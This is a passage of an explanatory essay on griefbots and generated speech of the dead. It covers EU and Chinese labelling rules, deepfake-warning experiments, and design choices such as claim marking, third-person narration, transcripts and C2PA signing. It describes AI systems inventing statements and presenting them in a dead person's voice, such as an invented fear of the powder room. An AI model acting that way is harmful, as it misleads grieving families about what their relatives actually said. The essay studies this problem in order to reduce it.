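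A widow who uses a griefbot at home has no duty to label anything. The company that built it must tell her that it is AI, unless that is obvious. If she uploaded her husband's letters herself, the company could easily argue that it is. The griefbot's output also normally needs a machine-readable mark, but the Commission allows an exception for live output that nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and users know that the content is artificial. A spoken conversation with a griefbot might qualify, though a family would later find this kind of output the hardest to trace.

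None of these duties requires anyone to disclose that a dead person never said the words. The notice on a fake recording only has to reveal that it is artificial, so Bourdain's real email and the line about the powder room could carry identical labels. The Commission says machine-readable marks focus on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and warns providers against processing information about the creator for this purpose.

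Under the exception for published text, a museum could print ten generated remarks attributed to Wolff on its website without labelling them as AI-generated, provided that a historian reviews them and the museum accepts editorial responsibility and publishes its contact details. Readers could find out who is responsible for the page, which is valuable, but they would not be told that Wolff never made the remarks. The Commission treats fact-checking as a minimum part of the review, and a good fact-checker would reject an invented quotation, but a careless one might check only whether the events they describe took place.

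### What Chinese law requires

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible notice on generated content that could confuse the public. They also require a hidden mark in the file's metadata, which identifies the company that supplied the service. Platforms must look for the mark and add their own notice when they find it, whereas the EU guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve such marks.

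China has also had rules for human-like interaction services since 15 July 2026. According to Just Security, they cover services offered to the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality, thought patterns and way of communicating, and that keep up an emotional interaction, which describes griefbots well. But the rules exempt ordinary question-and-answer tools, and most of the mourners whom Li and Lan interviewed had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so it is unclear how many home-made griefbots the rules cover. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* adds that providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft rules would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI and not a person.

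A separate draft on "digital humans" was still awaiting a decision in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it would require a prominent sign containing the words "digital human" for as long as the figure is on screen. Someone who starts watching halfway through would see the sign, and a screenshot would usually include it. But a "digital human" can recite real or invented letters, and these Chinese rules don't seem to require a service to disclose which.

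### Whether warnings stop people relying on a fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a warning stronger than "AI-generated". Before watching a fake video, some participants read that someone had identified it as a deepfake and that deepfakes can show people saying things they never said. In two experiments, a local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in a third, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answers.

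The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason. In the comparison group, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

| Experiment | Fake video, no warning | Fake video, warning | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 175 people | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Bribe, 275 people | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Eating meat, 223 people | 87.5% | 56.0% | None |

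So the warning removed a good deal of the video's influence, but a lot remained. Psychologists often measure such differences with Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

In the first experiment, people who saw the fake with a warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, while the comparison group gave −0.40, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations (d = 0.96). In the second experiment, d was 0.60. The third had no comparison group, but warned viewers of the fake gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw a real video without a warning (d = 0.53).

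In each experiment, between 45% and 54% of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the result.

Those figures may exaggerate how irrational people were. The official didn't exist, so there were no facts about him outside the story. Some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film, whom viewers still consider a murderer even though they know an actor played him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the written explanations suggested it.

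Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a test closer to testimony. In a video, a simulated witness told a podcast that she had seen a local politician driving away from a hit-and-run. The two experiments each had 1,250 British participants in five groups. Some groups read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". One group read only a description of the accident that didn't accuse the politician.

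The warning lowered ratings of his guilt in both experiments. It accounted for 12.6% of the variation in the first and 6.0% in the second, after excluding variation due to the other factors tested. But with or without the warning, people who saw the video judged him guiltier than people who had read only the description. The second experiment also described the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with old fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

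Part of the remaining effect may have come from the accusation rather than the video. People who had read only the description had never heard that anyone suspected the politician. A written rumour might have influenced them too, but Spearing and colleagues did not test that.

They suggest that a correction can leave a gap in someone's account of events. People who are told that the politician wasn't driving, but not who was, may fall back on the answer they were told to ignore. The grandson who asks whether his grandmother was afraid is in a similar position. If he learns that the line about the powder room is invented, he has nothing to replace it with.

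People's feelings may be harder to correct than their factual beliefs. PsyPost reports a study in which American and Dutch voters thought less of the politicians Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma after seeing altered videos of them, even though the voters suspected the videos were fake.

A warning can also make people distrust real testimony. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 89.7% of people who saw a genuine video without a warning relied on it to find the official guilty, compared with 65.8% of those who read a false warning that it was a deepfake. A single "AI" sign over a museum exhibit that mixes recorded and generated answers could therefore make visitors doubt the recorded answers without making them disregard the generated ones.

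None of these experiments involved a dead person or a bereaved viewer. The warnings came seconds before a video of two minutes or less, whereas a mourner may see one notice and then talk to a griefbot for a year.

### First person and third person

One alternative to a warning is to stop the software speaking as the dead person. Manning and colleagues compared this design with first-person speech. They recruited 16 bereaved people through social media and personal contacts, all but two of them under 40. In a Zoom session of about an hour, each participant typed to a simulation that spoke as the dead person and to a narrator that spoke about that person like a family archivist, for around 20 minutes each. The order was random. Participants met the operator who relayed GPT-4's replies, and each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. The researchers then interviewed the participants and studied the chat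 logs.

Participants almost always found the first-person version more believable. One woman thanked the simulation for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. Others wanted more distance, and one preferred the narrator because it "felt less like impersonating". Another found the narrator more like her grandmother, who used to deliver monologues and rarely held a conversation.

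Participants cared most about whether a reply felt right. One man's simulated stepfather had the facts correct, but the man lost interest after it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. The woman with the promised visit accepted the Spanish endearment "mija". She noticed other Spanish phrases that her grandmother wouldn't have said, but chose to overlook them.

Manning and colleagues describe this as putting emotional accuracy above factual accuracy. But their participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they could judge those replies by little except tone. The finding may partly reflect what mourners can check as well as what they care about.

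Several people treated the narrator as the dead person. Some addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had said it would speak about that grandparent. One man began, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path", and asked what his grandfather would tell him. The narrator described what the grandfather would have said, and the man answered, "That sounds like him." Nobody made the opposite mistake of treating the first-person version as a narrator.

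This doesn't show that they were confused. People talk to gravestones without expecting to be heard, and one participant explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" The man's "That sounds like him" is more troubling, because he accepted a guess as typical of his grandfather based on its tone. The study didn't test whether he would later remember the advice as something his grandfather had said.

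The study has other limits. Sixteen participants are too few to show how common any reaction is, and Manning and colleagues warn that people in other cultures may respond differently to contact with the dead. Participants used each version only once. The operator could regenerate a reply that seemed out of place, which a commercial service would rarely do. Participants also knew which version was meant to be the person and which the narrator, so the descriptions may have shaped their reactions.

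### One question put to seven designs

Ward thinks the risk of distorted memory depends on how a system is designed, and a single question can show large differences between designs. Suppose the woman from the munitions factory left some letters and her three clips, which cover her age, her work and what she told her mother. Neither the letters nor the clips mention fear. Her grandson asks, "Were you ever frightened there?"

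| Design | What he gets |
|---|---|
| Unmarked generation | "I was terrified of the powder room, but I never told my mother." |
| Original recording | Her clip about filling shells, with the interviewer's question, "What was the work like?", on the screen |
| Separate marks | "I was fourteen [her words]. The work was hard [inferred]. I was terrified of the powder room [invented]." |
| Refusal | "Nothing she left mentions fear." |
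| Third-person narration | "She was terrified of the powder room, but she never told her mother." |
| Saved transcript | The unmarked reply, stored with its date and the passages the model received |
| Provenance metadata | The unmarked reply, in an audio file with a signed record that software generated it |

Third-person narration, transcripts and metadata don't remove the invented material. They may still be worth having, but they only help people understand where that material came from.

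Archives that play recorded answers could easily show the interviewer's original question with each clip, which would keep the worst mismatches from misleading viewers. If the software wrongly played "No, never", the grandson would see that the interviewer had asked her whether she told her mother what went on there. Gutter's "Yes" about Trump would look equally out of place. The archive still couldn't answer the grandson's question about fear, but he would know that the clip was the closest answer she had recorded.

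To mark what is recorded, inferred or invented in a reply, a system first has to split the reply into separate claims, because a sentence such as "I was fourteen and terrified" can combine a recorded age with an invented feeling. It then looks for each claim in the sources. A program can easily check exact quotations by comparing them with the source letter by letter. Telling an inference from an invention takes judgement, which would usually come from another language model.

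Suppose a griefbot makes 1,000 claims: 500 quotations, 300 fair inferences and 200 inventions. The checker labels them all correctly except for one invention in ten, which it marks as inferred. The family then sees 320 claims marked as inferred, of which 20, or one in 16, are inventions. Those 20 could do more harm than they would without the checker, because they now seem to have passed a check. Spearing and colleagues mention research suggesting that when some false content is labelled, people may assume that unlabelled content is accurate. Fair inferences can also be wrong, since even a model given a person's whole interview failed to match their answers about three times in ten.

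Marks on a screen also don't help someone who is listening. A simple remedy would be to use the dead woman's voice only for her recorded words and a clearly different voice for everything else. Her grandson could then hear which words were hers. He would lose some of the closeness that Manning's participants valued, and one of them found the narrator "a little inhuman". A family could reasonably choose to keep her voice throughout a private conversation to avoid that loss, but a museum has much less justification for doing so.

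A refusal should come from the system, not the simulated person. If a simulated woman says "I don't remember", the system has invented that too, because the real woman may have remembered and never written it down. If the system says "Nothing she left mentions fear", somebody can check that against her papers. A strict system might decline most questions, but the user would learn something true about the record and could then ask a relative.

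**Narrating in the third person.** A narrator removes the false impression that the dead person is speaking, but "she was terrified" may sound even more authoritative than "I was terrified", because it reads like biography. A narrator can say "perhaps" and "her letters suggest" more naturally than a simulation of the dead person can, so this design works best when the developer also requires the narrator to give the source of each claim.

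**Saving transcripts.** A transcript is most useful years later. If the grandson tells his children about the powder room, one of them could search the saved conversations and find that the story first appeared in a generated reply. The woman who couldn't place the windy day with the scarf could have confirmed that the bot mentioned it first, though not whether it had happened. The family needs its own copy in case the company closes, and the copy has to show which words came from the mourner and which from the program. Mourners may tell a griefbot things they don't want their children to read, so they could keep only its claims about the dead person and delete the rest.

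**Signing the file.** C2PA is an open standard for provenance metadata, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

1. The software that makes a file calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a manifest, a record that might state that a generative model produced the audio.
3. It signs the hash and the manifest with a secret key.
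4. Anyone who receives the file can use software to recalculate the hash and check the signature.

If the check succeeds, the recipient knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. The check doesn't prove that the record is true, and even a correct record that software generated the voice doesn't show whose words the voice is reading. A museum could add the scriptwriter's name and the source of each line, but doing so is optional.

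The manifest is normally stored inside the file, so ordinary copying often loses it. A website may remove it when compressing an upload. Someone who films the screen with a phone, or follows the advice of 2wai's chief executive and records a bedtime story from the screen, makes a new file without it. Developers can add an invisible watermark that survives some kinds of copying and lets software find a stored copy of the manifest, but the watermark is lost when a pupil types a sentence from the file into a presentation.

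A missing manifest is weak evidence that a recording was generated, because nearly every genuine recording from the last century also lacks one. C2PA may therefore be more useful to archives for their real recordings than for generated ones. If the USC Shoah Foundation signed each of Gutter's clips, a teacher could check that a copy matched the foundation's version. Anyone who claimed that software had made the clip would then have to accuse the foundation of forgery.

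When people copy text by hand, the disclosure is safest in the sentence itself. A program could reply, "I have no record of it, but many women in factories like hers were afraid of explosions." That tells the grandson what information the system has without making a claim about her in particular. He could still shorten it to "she was afraid of explosions" when he repeats it at a memorial service, but the claim would then be his, and his aunt could ask him how he knows.
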